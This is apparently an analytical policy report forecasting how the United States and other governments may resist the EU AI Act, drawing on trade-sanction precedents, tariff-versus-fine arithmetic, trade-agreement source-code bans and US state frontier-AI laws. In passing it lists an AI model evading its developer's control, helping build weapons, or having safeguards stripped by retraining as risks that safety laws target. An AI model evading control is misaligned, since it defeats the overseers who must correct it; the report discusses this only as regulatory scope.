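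It also matters whether private parties can force enforcement. Private lawsuits kept reviving the data disputes, but nobody outside government could make the EU collect the carbon charge, even after its highest court upheld it. The AI Act is closer to the carbon charge in this respect.

An international alternative lets a government back down without appearing to give in, but the carbon charge and the digital taxes suggest that the outcome depends on whether the rule stays in force while the alternative is being negotiated. No global AI safety agreement exists that could replace the EU's rules, so the Commission cannot yet back down in this way.

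Companies that need a market usually obey its rules, whatever their own government wants. They have more influence over how hard that government fights the rules. Most large American AI developers signed the EU's AI code, so Washington has had less reason to fight for them than for Google, though this could change after the first large fine.

Eight cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations, but the one that fits best is that resistance works when a politician can grant a concession quickly and expects it to end the threat. The Commission could easily postpone an AI investigation, but Canada's experience gives it little reason to expect lower tariffs in return.

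### How often retaliation works

Section 301 disputes are the closest large sample, because in each one the United States was trying to change another government's policy. Bayard and Elliott (1994), in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, assessed 72 cases that ended between 1975 and 1993 and found that the United States at least partly achieved its aims in about half of them.

Elliott and Richardson extended this sample to 87 cases. They counted 11 clear successes, 34 partial successes, 30 marginal failures and 12 clear failures. In a marginal failure, the other government signed an agreement but did not carry it out, or later reversed it. Clear and partial successes together made up 45 of the 87 cases (52%). Benavente (2010) continued the count to 2009 in *Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism* and found 69 successes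 in 117 cases (59%), but only 14 in the 30 cases against the European Community (47%).

Many of these disputes were about farm goods. The Congressional Research Service counted 130 US cases since 1974, only 35 of which began after the WTO gained stronger powers to settle disputes in 1995. In Elliott and Richardson's sample, the United States succeeded more often against tariffs, quotas and other barriers at the border (20 of 27 cases, or 74%) than against other practices (25 of 60, or 42%). The AI Act belongs with the other practices.

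Their statistical model gives a rough estimate for the EU. It first calculates a score:

score = −0.891 + 4.907 × (exports to the US ÷ national income) + 0.031 × (US trade deficit in $ billion) + 1.119 (for border barriers only)

The EU's goods exports to the United States are about 3% of its national income. With the average deficit in the sample, $10 billion, the score for a rule like the AI Act is:

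−0.891 + 4.907 × 0.03 + 0.031 × 10 ≈ −0.43

The normal distribution converts this score into a 33% chance of success. But the actual American goods deficit with the EU is more than $200 billion. Using that figure in the equation makes success almost certain, which is not believable because the model's data included no deficit nearly as large.

Threatening sanctions appears to work better than imposing them. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) compared American disputes that ended before sanctions with those in which the United States imposed them. Success meant that the other government changed its policy and carried out the change. Benavente's figures, in the last row, cover only cases in which the United States published a list of goods it might penalise, or imposed sanctions, without first winning an international ruling.

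| Disputes | Success without sanctions | Success with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade (Drezner, 86 cases) | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards (Drezner, 33 cases) | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules (Drezner, 76 cases) | 92% | 53% |
| Trade (Benavente, 32 cases) | 71% | 33% |

This doesn't mean that carrying out a threat makes it less effective, because a government willing to give way has good reason to do so before sanctions start, which leaves the hardest cases to reach sanctions. Elliott and Richardson found no evidence that explicit public threats improved the chance of success. The environmental figures are also a poor guide to resistance against the AI Act, since in those cases the United States wanted other countries to adopt stricter rules.

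Sanctions over foreign policy have a worse record. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Gary Hufbauer writes that he and his co-authors counted about a third of 224 episodes as successes. He calls their standard "tolerant" because the sanctioning country needs to achieve only part of its aim, though the sanctions must have contributed substantially. By that standard, the success rate was 46% when the two countries had been on good terms and 18% when they had been hostile. Since 1970, the United States has succeeded in only 11 of the 54 episodes in which it acted alone. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of the data and accepted only 5% of the episodes as successes.

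Like the list of eight disputes, these samples leave out threats that never became public. Missing threats can change the results considerably. In an example from Drezner, one database listed five cases in the 1990s in which Russia imposed sanctions, with a 40% success rate. His own search, which included threats, found 39 cases and a 59% success rate.

Newer databases include more threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), covers 1,412 cases, 40% of which never went beyond a threat. But its cases come mainly from news archives, so it probably misses most private warnings. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, by Walentek and colleagues, uses an earlier or later version of the same data and finds that threats worked better when the threatened sanctions would cost the target more.

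Even a complete record of public disputes would reveal little about how powerful Section 301 is. The United States has little reason to start a case it is sure to lose, and if it is sure to win, the other side will probably settle first. The remaining disputes are those with uncertain outcomes, so one would expect a success rate near 50% whether Section 301 is powerful or weak.

A reasonable starting point is a 40% chance that the EU would make at least a partial concession in response to a serious American threat against the AI Act. This is between the 33% from the model and the 47% for past cases against Europe. The concession would more likely be a delay or a smaller fine than a change to the Act.

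### What a fine is worth in tariffs

OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, or roughly €12 billion, so the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be:

3% × €12 billion = €360 million

One extra percentage point of American tariff on all EU goods would cost about €5.3 billion a year, as in the comparison with Google's fine. It would therefore cost as much as OpenAI's largest fine in about 25 days. The balance changes for larger companies:

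| Developer's yearly revenue | Largest fine | Equivalent tariff increase for one year |
|---|---|---|
| €12 billion (about OpenAI's in 2025) | €0.36 billion | 0.07 points |
| €50 billion (hypothetical) | €1.5 billion | 0.28 points |
| €350 billion (about Google's) | €10.5 billion | 2 points |

One percentage point of tariff for a year costs more than the largest fine that any developer with revenue below about €177 billion could face. A developer of OpenAI's size that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose €2.4 billion a year by withdrawing completely, less than half the cost of the tariff.

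American importers would pay the tariff, and European exporters would bear only part of it through lower prices and lost sales. If they bore a fifth of it, they would still lose about €1.1 billion a year, three times OpenAI's largest fine.

The United States can therefore always threaten to do more damage than an AI fine would. But the EU should compare the fine with what a concession would actually gain, which depends on how much the concession changes the chance of a tariff:

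value of conceding = cost of tariff × (chance if the EU enforces − chance if it concedes)

By January 2026 President Trump had made 49 tariff threats and carried out about a quarter of them, according to a Bloomberg count in Treasury & Risk's *Trump carries out one in four tariff threats* (2026). Suppose the chance of a one-point tariff is 25% if the Commission fines OpenAI and 20% if it does not, since Trump may impose the tariff for another reason. Conceding would then be worth 5% of the tariff's €5.3 billion cost, or €265 million. This is less than the largest fine, and conceding would also show other developers that their government can protect them. If conceding reduced the chance of the tariff from 25% to zero, it would be worth about €1.3 billion.

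By this calculation, a tariff over a single AI fine also looks like a bad bargain for the United States, because American importers could pay billions to save one company a few hundred million. The threat is more believable if Washington wants to weaken European technology rules in general, or if it links AI to tariffs it already charges or plans to charge for other reasons.

### American tariffs and the new Congress

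Such linkage could happen soon. The United States is accepting public comments until 5 January 2027 on the tariffs it proposed in November, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The tariffs could take effect in February or March, according to 冯's *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (2026). The Commission may be opening its first AI investigations at the same time.

The proposed rate for the EU keeps to the 2025 trade deal, so the Commission has a reason to avoid upsetting the deal. But a higher rate in response to an AI fine would probably need a new Section 301 case, which could take about four months if it moved as fast as the 2026 forced labour cases.

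There is about a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 the United States will collect a tariff whose official notice gives the AI Act as a reason. It has threatened tariffs over digital taxes since 2019 but has never collected one, and by early December 2026 it had not opened a formal case over the Digital Markets Act.

Quiet bargaining is much more likely. There is about an even chance that a major news organisation will report by the end of 2027 that American officials offered tariff relief in return for leniency under the AI Act. They reportedly made such an offer over platform rules in 2026. A year of AI investigations without any such report would suggest that Washington treats AI differently from platform rules. If the Commission fines an American developer, there is about a 90% chance that a senior American official will publicly condemn the fine within a week, because the US trade representative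 condemned Google's fine the same day.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. 冯 reports that Ron Wyden, who will lead the Senate Finance Committee, has promised to use every available tool to end what he calls tariff chaos. The committee can hold hearings and block trade bills, but Trump can veto a bill that takes away his tariff powers, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

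Democrats have also resisted foreign rules. Barack Obama signed the law against the airline carbon charge, and Joe Biden's administration prepared tariffs over six countries' digital taxes. The new Congress is therefore more likely to block new laws against European rules than to protect Europe from tariffs. The chance that by the end of 2027 it will forbid American companies to comply with the AI Act is about 2%. The chance that it will pass a shield law covering foreign fines on AI developers is about 5%, because the current bills have mostly Republican supporters and expire in January.

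### China and the middle-sized economies

China will probably object to particular requests for information rather than to the AI Act as a whole, since it also requires security assessments of AI services. There is about a 15% chance that its Justice Ministry will publicly declare a Commission demand under the AI Act improper by the end of 2027. The ministry made two such findings in the first five months of Decree 835, but both concerned broad demands in subsidy cases. Chinese developers can also often avoid a conflict by leaving the European market. A published finding would count against this forecast, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence for it, because the ministry can also notify companies privately.

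Among the middle-sized economies, India is the most likely to resist the EU. It told its airlines to withhold emissions data in 2012, and its large outsourcing industry may have to follow the EU's rules on high-risk AI when European clients use its systems. But those rules do not apply until December 2027. There is about a 5% chance that India will take a countermeasure against the AI Act by the end of 2027, such as telling companies to withhold information. An official order or tariff would count against this forecast.

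Britain, Canada and South Korea have even less reason to retaliate. They have few developers of the most advanced models, and Britain and South Korea apply their own digital laws to foreign companies. There is about a 2% chance that any of the three will forbid compliance with a foreign AI law, or impose a tariff over one, by the end of 2027.

These governments are more likely to come under American pressure over their own AI rules. According to 冯, USTR has said it would cap the new tariff on India at 17% if the two countries reach a trade deal, and charge 25% otherwise. The United States imported about $87 billion of goods from India in 2024, so the difference could come to as much as $7 billion a year in tariffs. Few AI rules would be worth that much to an Indian government. South Korea faces a proposed rate of up to 15%. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners,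 the EU included* (2026) does not list Britain or Canada among the 14 targets, although the United States can threaten them in other ways.

There is about a 20% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least one of these four governments will publicly delay or narrow a requirement in its AI rules as part of a trade deal with the United States. South Korea is the most exposed because its AI law is already in force, but its fines are small, which gives Washington little to complain about.

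### Forecasts for each duty

The next forecasts concern the EU's rules for general-purpose models and also run to the end of 2027.

| Duty or power | Forecast | Likelihood | Reason | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Most large American developers keep supplying the required documents | 95% | It costs little and most signed the code | Most of them openly refuse |
| Incident reports | Washington does not forbid reports to the Commission | 95% | American officials want similar information | An order restricting such reports |
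| Outside testing | An EU body tests at least one new leading American model in 2027 | 85% | The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing two in 2026 | A year without such a test |
| Model access | The Commission does not publicly order an American developer to open a model | 85% | Both sides can avoid a court case by agreeing on access | A published order |
| Fines | The Commission does not fine an American model developer | 80% | The fastest platform cases took 13 months | A fine |
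| Withdrawal | The Commission does not order a leading American model off the market | 97% | It can order smaller changes first | A withdrawal or recall order |

These duties differ in how much they burden a developer and how much they reveal. Paperwork and incident reports are a light burden, and the Commission can keep them confidential. Model access is more sensitive because an evaluator may learn how to copy or attack the model. Washington already treated model weights as a security matter in the chip rule of January 2025, which it later abandoned. If it resists a European safety duty before the first fine, the most likely cause is a demand for deep access to a model.

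If the Commission opens its first investigations in December 2026 or January 2027 and moves at the pace of the first platform cases, it would reach a decision in early 2028. A fine for withholding information or giving misleading answers could come sooner. If the Commission fines an American developer by the end of 2027, there is about an 85% chance that the fine will be below 0.5% of the developer's turnover. The three fines on American companies under the Digital Markets Act were all below 0.3%.

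Developers may also choose to withhold models from the EU. There is about a 35% chance that at least one of the leading American developers will keep a new model out of the EU for three months or more while offering it in the United States. Blocking European users is easy when a service runs on the developer's own servers. But Europe is a large market and a rival could take the customers, so it is more likely that every leading developer will release its new models in both places within three months.

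### How AI may depart from the precedents

The most important difference may be that Europe needs the product it is regulating. The United States did not threaten to cut off Europe's access to Google when the EU fined the company, but it could restrict European access to advanced models or, as Trump threatened in 2025, to the chips that run them. Like China's controls on rare earths, such a restriction could hurt companies faster than a tariff. If so, the comparison between tariffs and fines would understate American leverage.

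It would also be expensive for the United States, because American developers would lose European revenue and European customers would have a strong reason to switch to Mistral or to Chinese models with published weights. The threat would therefore work best while American models were clearly better and Europeans had built important services on them.

A serious AI accident could make American retaliation less likely. American officials did not want the EU's digital taxes or carbon charge to succeed, but they might want the Commission's information about a model that had attacked American hospitals or banks. If Congress then adopted similar testing and reporting duties, developers would gain little by escaping the European ones, and American officials would find it harder to call them unfair. The two sides could still fight over who may examine the model if that might reveal a secret important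 to American security.

AI also changes faster than the older disputes progressed. In Hufbauer's data, successful sanctions took an average of 4.4 years, and the Commission needed 28 months to reach its decision on Google. Developers replace their leading models much sooner than that. A government resisting an AI rule may only need to delay each decision until the developer has moved on to its next model.

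## Whether resistance weakens safety requirements

Resistance could weaken a safety requirement in six ways. The regulating state could delay the requirement, repeal it, narrow it or quietly stop enforcing it. Other governments could decide not to copy it, and companies could keep a product off the regulating state's market.

So far the EU has not repealed, postponed or narrowed the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Quiet non-enforcement would be harder to notice. If the Commission did nothing about a worrying incident report, outsiders could not tell whether it was declining to enforce the rules or the developer had already fixed the problem. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know whether such non-enforcement is occurring.

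American pressure has had clearer effects outside the EU. Since 2025, governments in Asia and Latin America have promised the United States not to impose certain digital rules. Some of these promises would limit what officials can demand from AI developers, and any that are written into trade agreements can stay in force long after the disputes that produced them.

### The ban on demanding source code

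Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. Technology companies feared that governments would demand it as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to local competitors. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020, bans such demands.

The ban is in Article 19.16 of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, as published by Global Affairs Canada. A member government may not require access to source code owned by a company from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

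Under an exception, regulators and courts can demand source code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it against unauthorised disclosure.

Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, considers this exception too narrow because officials may need to see the code to find grounds for an investigation, and by then the software may already have done harm. It also objects that the clause limits audits by independent experts. CCIA (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, argues that the agreement's digital rules have left governments enough room to change their laws, and that other countries have since put similar rules in their own agreements.

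Public Citizen overstates the timing problem, because officials can inspect or examine software before it harms anyone. Its point about auditors is stronger, since the exception mentions only regulatory bodies and courts.

### A demand for a model before its release

Suppose Canada required American developers to let officials test each new model before selling it to Canadians. Whether this would break the agreement depends on what the officials wanted to see:

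| Canada's demand | Likely position under Article 19.16 |
|---|---|
| Use of the model through an ordinary interface | Legal, because officials see answers and no code |
| The model's weights | Unclear, because weights come from training and no programmer writes them |
| The training code of every new model | Probably illegal, because access would be a condition of sale |
| The training code of one model that a regulator is examining | Probably legal under the exception |
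| The same code for a private auditor | Doubtful, because the exception covers only regulators and courts |

The clause would therefore block little of today's testing. Evaluators mostly just need to use a model, preferably with its filters off, to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They need the weights for deeper checks, such as testing whether a thief could remove the model's safeguards by retraining it.

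A developer could argue that the weights are part of an algorithm. Canada could answer that the ban covers only algorithms expressed in source code, and that developers store weights separately. The three governments may settle this in their current review. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results, though ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, found no published proposal. If a side letter extended the ban to weights, Canada and Mexico would find it much harder to require deep tests of American models.

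Canada could also invoke the agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. It would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work, which is difficult when the danger is still hypothetical.

Article 19.16 protects companies only against foreign governments. California could demand OpenAI's source code in circumstances where Canada could not, although Canadians use the same models. The EU has no such clause with the United States, so the Commission's access to American models depends on EU law. The EU accepted a similar ban on source code demands in its 2020 trade agreement with Britain.

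### Digital terms in the new trade agreements

By August 2026 the United States had signed ten "agreements on reciprocal trade", according to the list in USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions*. It had also reached looser arrangements with other governments, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and India. In most of these deals, the other government changes some of its rules and the United States limits its tariffs.

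In the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), Malaysia promises not to impose discriminatory digital services taxes or other measures that discriminate against American digital services. It must also consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". A footnote affirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest.

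The Malaysian ban on forced disclosure is much wider than Article 19.16. Malaysia may not make American companies hand over, or give access to, "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. Weights are clearly proprietary, and a developer could argue that even supervised use of an unreleased model is access to a particular technology. But the exception for regulators covers only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. A Malaysian regulator investigating an accident could demand the training code but might have no right to the weights.

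Malaysia also kept the power to require access to software in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to the extent needed for the infrastructure to work. It can still order a company to change its source code to comply with the law.

The ban in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026) is almost identical. It has the same exception for regulators but not the one for critical infrastructure. Indonesia's article on digital trade also lacks the footnote on regulating in the public interest.

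Malaysia and Indonesia must also admit American goods without retesting them if the goods meet American or international standards. They must make it easier to accept goods that American law does not require an independent body to test. These commitments cover goods, so they could apply to a robot or medical device containing AI, but probably not to an online chatbot. The United States does not promise to accept Malaysian or Indonesian tests in return.

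Other governments promised less. South Korea agreed that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or impose "unnecessary barriers" on them, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*. A neutral safety duty can't be discriminatory in the ordinary sense, but Washington could still call it an unnecessary barrier. KPMG's *Trade agreement frameworks include commitments to refrain from discrimination* (2025) quotes Guatemala's promise to refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital services.

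These texts may not last as long as the USMCA. Baker Botts' *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground* calls them a new species of trade agreement. The Malaysian and Indonesian texts let a government that thinks the other has breached the agreement act under its own law, without going to a tribunal. The United States also keeps the right to impose more tariffs. Malaysia can leave with 180 days' notice, and Indonesia with 30.

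After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, Malaysia's trade minister called the country's trade agreement with the United States "null and void", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). But by November he was negotiating to keep total tariffs at the 19% the agreement had promised, because the United States had mentioned a range of 18% to 25% (Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026)). Indonesia was still preparing to implement its agreement on 1 December, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions* (2026).

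Even an agreement with doubtful legal force can discourage a new rule. An official in Kuala Lumpur who wants to test AI models has to persuade the trade ministry that the tests won't raise the tariff on Malaysian electronics.

### Whether other governments copy the EU

In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that other governments would copy parts of the AI Act. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* gives several reasons why they might do so, besides lobbying by exporters. Other governments might think the EU's rules were good, and the EU might promote them in international bodies or make them a condition of trade. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the rules.

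Fewer governments have copied the EU's AI Act than expected. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, names Peru as the main imitator and lists only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died in January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, so his threats cannot explain its failure. South Korea has since brought its own AI law into force, and Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) reports that Vietnam has too.

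American pressure better explains the delay to South Korea's proposed law on online platforms, which would have regulated large companies in advance, much as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. According to Park (2025), the bill was likely to go on hold after the trade deal of November 2025. The Free Press Journal's *US Trade Concerns Delay South Korea’s Push For New Laws* (2025) also attributes the delay to American trade concerns. Two months after the deal, Trump threatened to raise the tariff on Korean goods to 25%, and Vice-President Vance reportedly warned Seoul about discriminatory digital rules (CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*).

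South Korea's AI law took effect that same January. The US government even helps companies comply with it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* tells American developers to assess their duties before entering the market. This suggests that Washington opposes competition rules more strongly than AI safety rules, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one country, whose law is less strict than the EU's and therefore easier to tolerate.

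Companies could still spread EU rules by following them worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this most likely for some high-risk products, such as medical devices, because making separate versions might require developers to split the design early. Nobody can check this prediction properly yet, since the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems.

The early data are mixed. The Thomson Reuters Foundation studied 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those mentioning the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation sees a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based". But the meaning of the 47% depends on how many companies in the sample were foreign. If the foreign share was 80%, European companies were about four and a half times as likely to mention the Act:

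(53% ÷ 20%) ÷ (47% ÷ 80%) ≈ 4.5

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mistral was the only developer whose privacy documents referred explicitly to the EU AI Act. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect on safety, because developers describe their safety tests elsewhere. A company can also mention a law without changing its practices.

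### AI products withheld from Europe

Developers have often released AI products late in Europe, usually because of rules on privacy or competition:

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Blocked in Italy for four weeks in 2023 | Privacy |
| Bard chatbot (Google) | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | Reached the EU in March 2025, nine months after Meta paused the launch | Privacy |
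| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU about five months after the United States, in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Llama models that process images (Meta) | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU from September 2024 | Mainly privacy |

None of these companies cited a requirement to test for dangerous abilities. Privacy and competition rules can require expensive changes to a product, such as letting users refuse to have their data used or opening a phone to competitors' software. Safety testing a finished model costs the developer less than these changes, and a large developer would probably run a similar test anyway.

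Regulators also got some of what they wanted from these delays. OpenAI geofenced Italy temporarily while it negotiated with regulators, and returned after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

Withholding a whole model is more serious for safety than withholding a feature. A developer that never places a model on the European market avoids the AI Act's duties for that model. Europeans lose access to it, and people elsewhere don't benefit from whatever the European tests would have found. If the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did, Europeans can still obtain the model in breach of its licence, but they then face its risks without the Act's protection.

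### Overlapping duties in three American states

A US developer that escaped the EU's safety rules would still face similar state rules at home. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
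| Training calculations that trigger the duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 for some duties, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Independent audit | The voluntary code expects outside evaluation in most cases | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

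All three states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the RAISE Act, these risks include a model helping someone create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or evading its developer's control, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The last two would include several of the break-ins the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about.

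The similarity is partly deliberate. New York's lawmakers amended their act to match California's more closely, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a developer's voluntary framework written to satisfy all three. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audits the first that any state has required for frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates them to 2028.

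CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state laws with the EU's Code of Practice and other frameworks. It finds broad agreement that developers should assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and disclose their safety plans. Nearly all the frameworks also require developers to protect their models from theft. This overlap suggests the duties reflect a widely shared view of what careful developers should do, which weakens the claim that the EU invented them to burden American companies.

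California's law may go further than the EU's in one respect. It requires large developers to send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The AI Act's research exemption may leave the Commission without authority over a model that never goes on sale.

California's and the EU's enforcement powers overlap much less. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation but cannot demand access to a model. The Commission can demand access, impose much larger fines and order a model off the market. If American pressure weakened the Commission's enforcement, the state laws would replace the reports it receives but not its inspections.

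The federal government has tried to override the state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how developers build models, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Congress had not adopted a federal approach by July.

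If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American safety would depend more on the duties that EU law places on AI developers. Those duties would also be easier to attack politically, because American developers would owe them only to foreigners.

### When resistance could improve a rule

Some foreign rules cost money without making anyone safer. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that EU rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them and whose circumstances they don't fit. A company in Colombia or Kenya may have to pay for European paperwork designed for a rich country with experienced regulators. On this view, resistance makes the regulating state consider the costs it imposes on people who can't vote there.

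Copying a rule can also spread its mistakes. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* finds that the AI Act covers the malicious use of AI unevenly, and argues that a rule has to be good before it can serve as a model. A government that waits for a better version may end up with a safer law than one that copies the Act now.

A simple calculation can help separate useful duties from wasteful ones:

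smallest useful reduction in risk = yearly cost of the duty ÷ cost of the accident

A duty that costs €20 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a €10 billion accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. A serious evaluation of a leading model could plausibly lower it that much, but a third report about an incident that two other governments already know about probably could not.

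Governments rarely target the wasteful parts of a rule. China and the United States opposed the airline carbon charge as a whole. Washington makes threats over platform rules to protect American companies from fines, whether or not the rule behind a fine is sensible. Resistance is more likely to improve a safety rule if the resisting government proposes a less burdensome way to get the same information. The American states do this to some extent by asking for similar reports while giving regulators fewer powers.

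### Designs that might draw less retaliation

A regulating state can try to make its rule harder to attack, but each way of doing so requires giving something up, and none has a strong record of preventing retaliation.

The simplest option is to define who must comply by a technical measure, such as the number of calculations used to train a model, without mentioning nationality or revenue. The EU does this for its strictest duties. The American states also start from this measure, but New York, for example, reserves some duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A technical threshold makes a charge of deliberate discrimination less convincing, but most developers above it are still American. It also measures danger poorly, because a small model can be dangerous if its developer trained it well. Raising the EU's threshold to the American level would avoid some complaints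 and exempt more models, such as one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which currently has duties under the AI Act but not under any of the three state laws.

Recognising another state's audits would spare developers repeated tests. The Commission could, for instance, accept an Illinois audit as part of the evidence it requires. If a full evaluation costs €5 million and five governments each require one, recognition would cut the bill from €25 million to €5 million. The €20 million saved is only about 0.17% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so a large developer would gain more from showing its secrets to fewer people.

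In return, the Commission would depend on auditors it does not supervise and on a law that Congress might override. It would therefore need the right to withdraw recognition and run its own test. Malaysia's and Indonesia's promises are a poor model because those countries must accept American procedures even for goods that no independent body has tested.

Shared standards would let one set of documents satisfy several governments, which could remove much of the wasteful cost. For instance, every government could accept the same incident form, due by the shortest of their deadlines. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the AI Act already suits this kind of cooperation because it mostly sets procedures and leaves room to revise them. But a standard that needs everyone's agreement takes time, and a state that dislikes the duty can help write a weak standard. Suspending a rule during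 talks is also dangerous, as the aviation compromise shows.

Joint testing does the most to address the objection that foreigners are inspecting American technology. American and European evaluators could test the same model together, doing the sensitive work in an American facility. National AI safety institutes ran a first joint exercise in November 2024, but they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so they did not have to solve the harder problem of sharing access to a secret model.

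Joint testing would make the Commission somewhat less independent. If it could test only when Washington agreed, the United States could block a test without imposing tariffs. Evaluators might also disagree about whether a model is safe, and the Commission would need its own copy of the results to defend a fine in court. It could avoid the worst of these problems by offering joint tests as one way to comply while keeping its power to order a separate test. American officials would then have a reason to take part, because if they refused, the Europeans could test without them.
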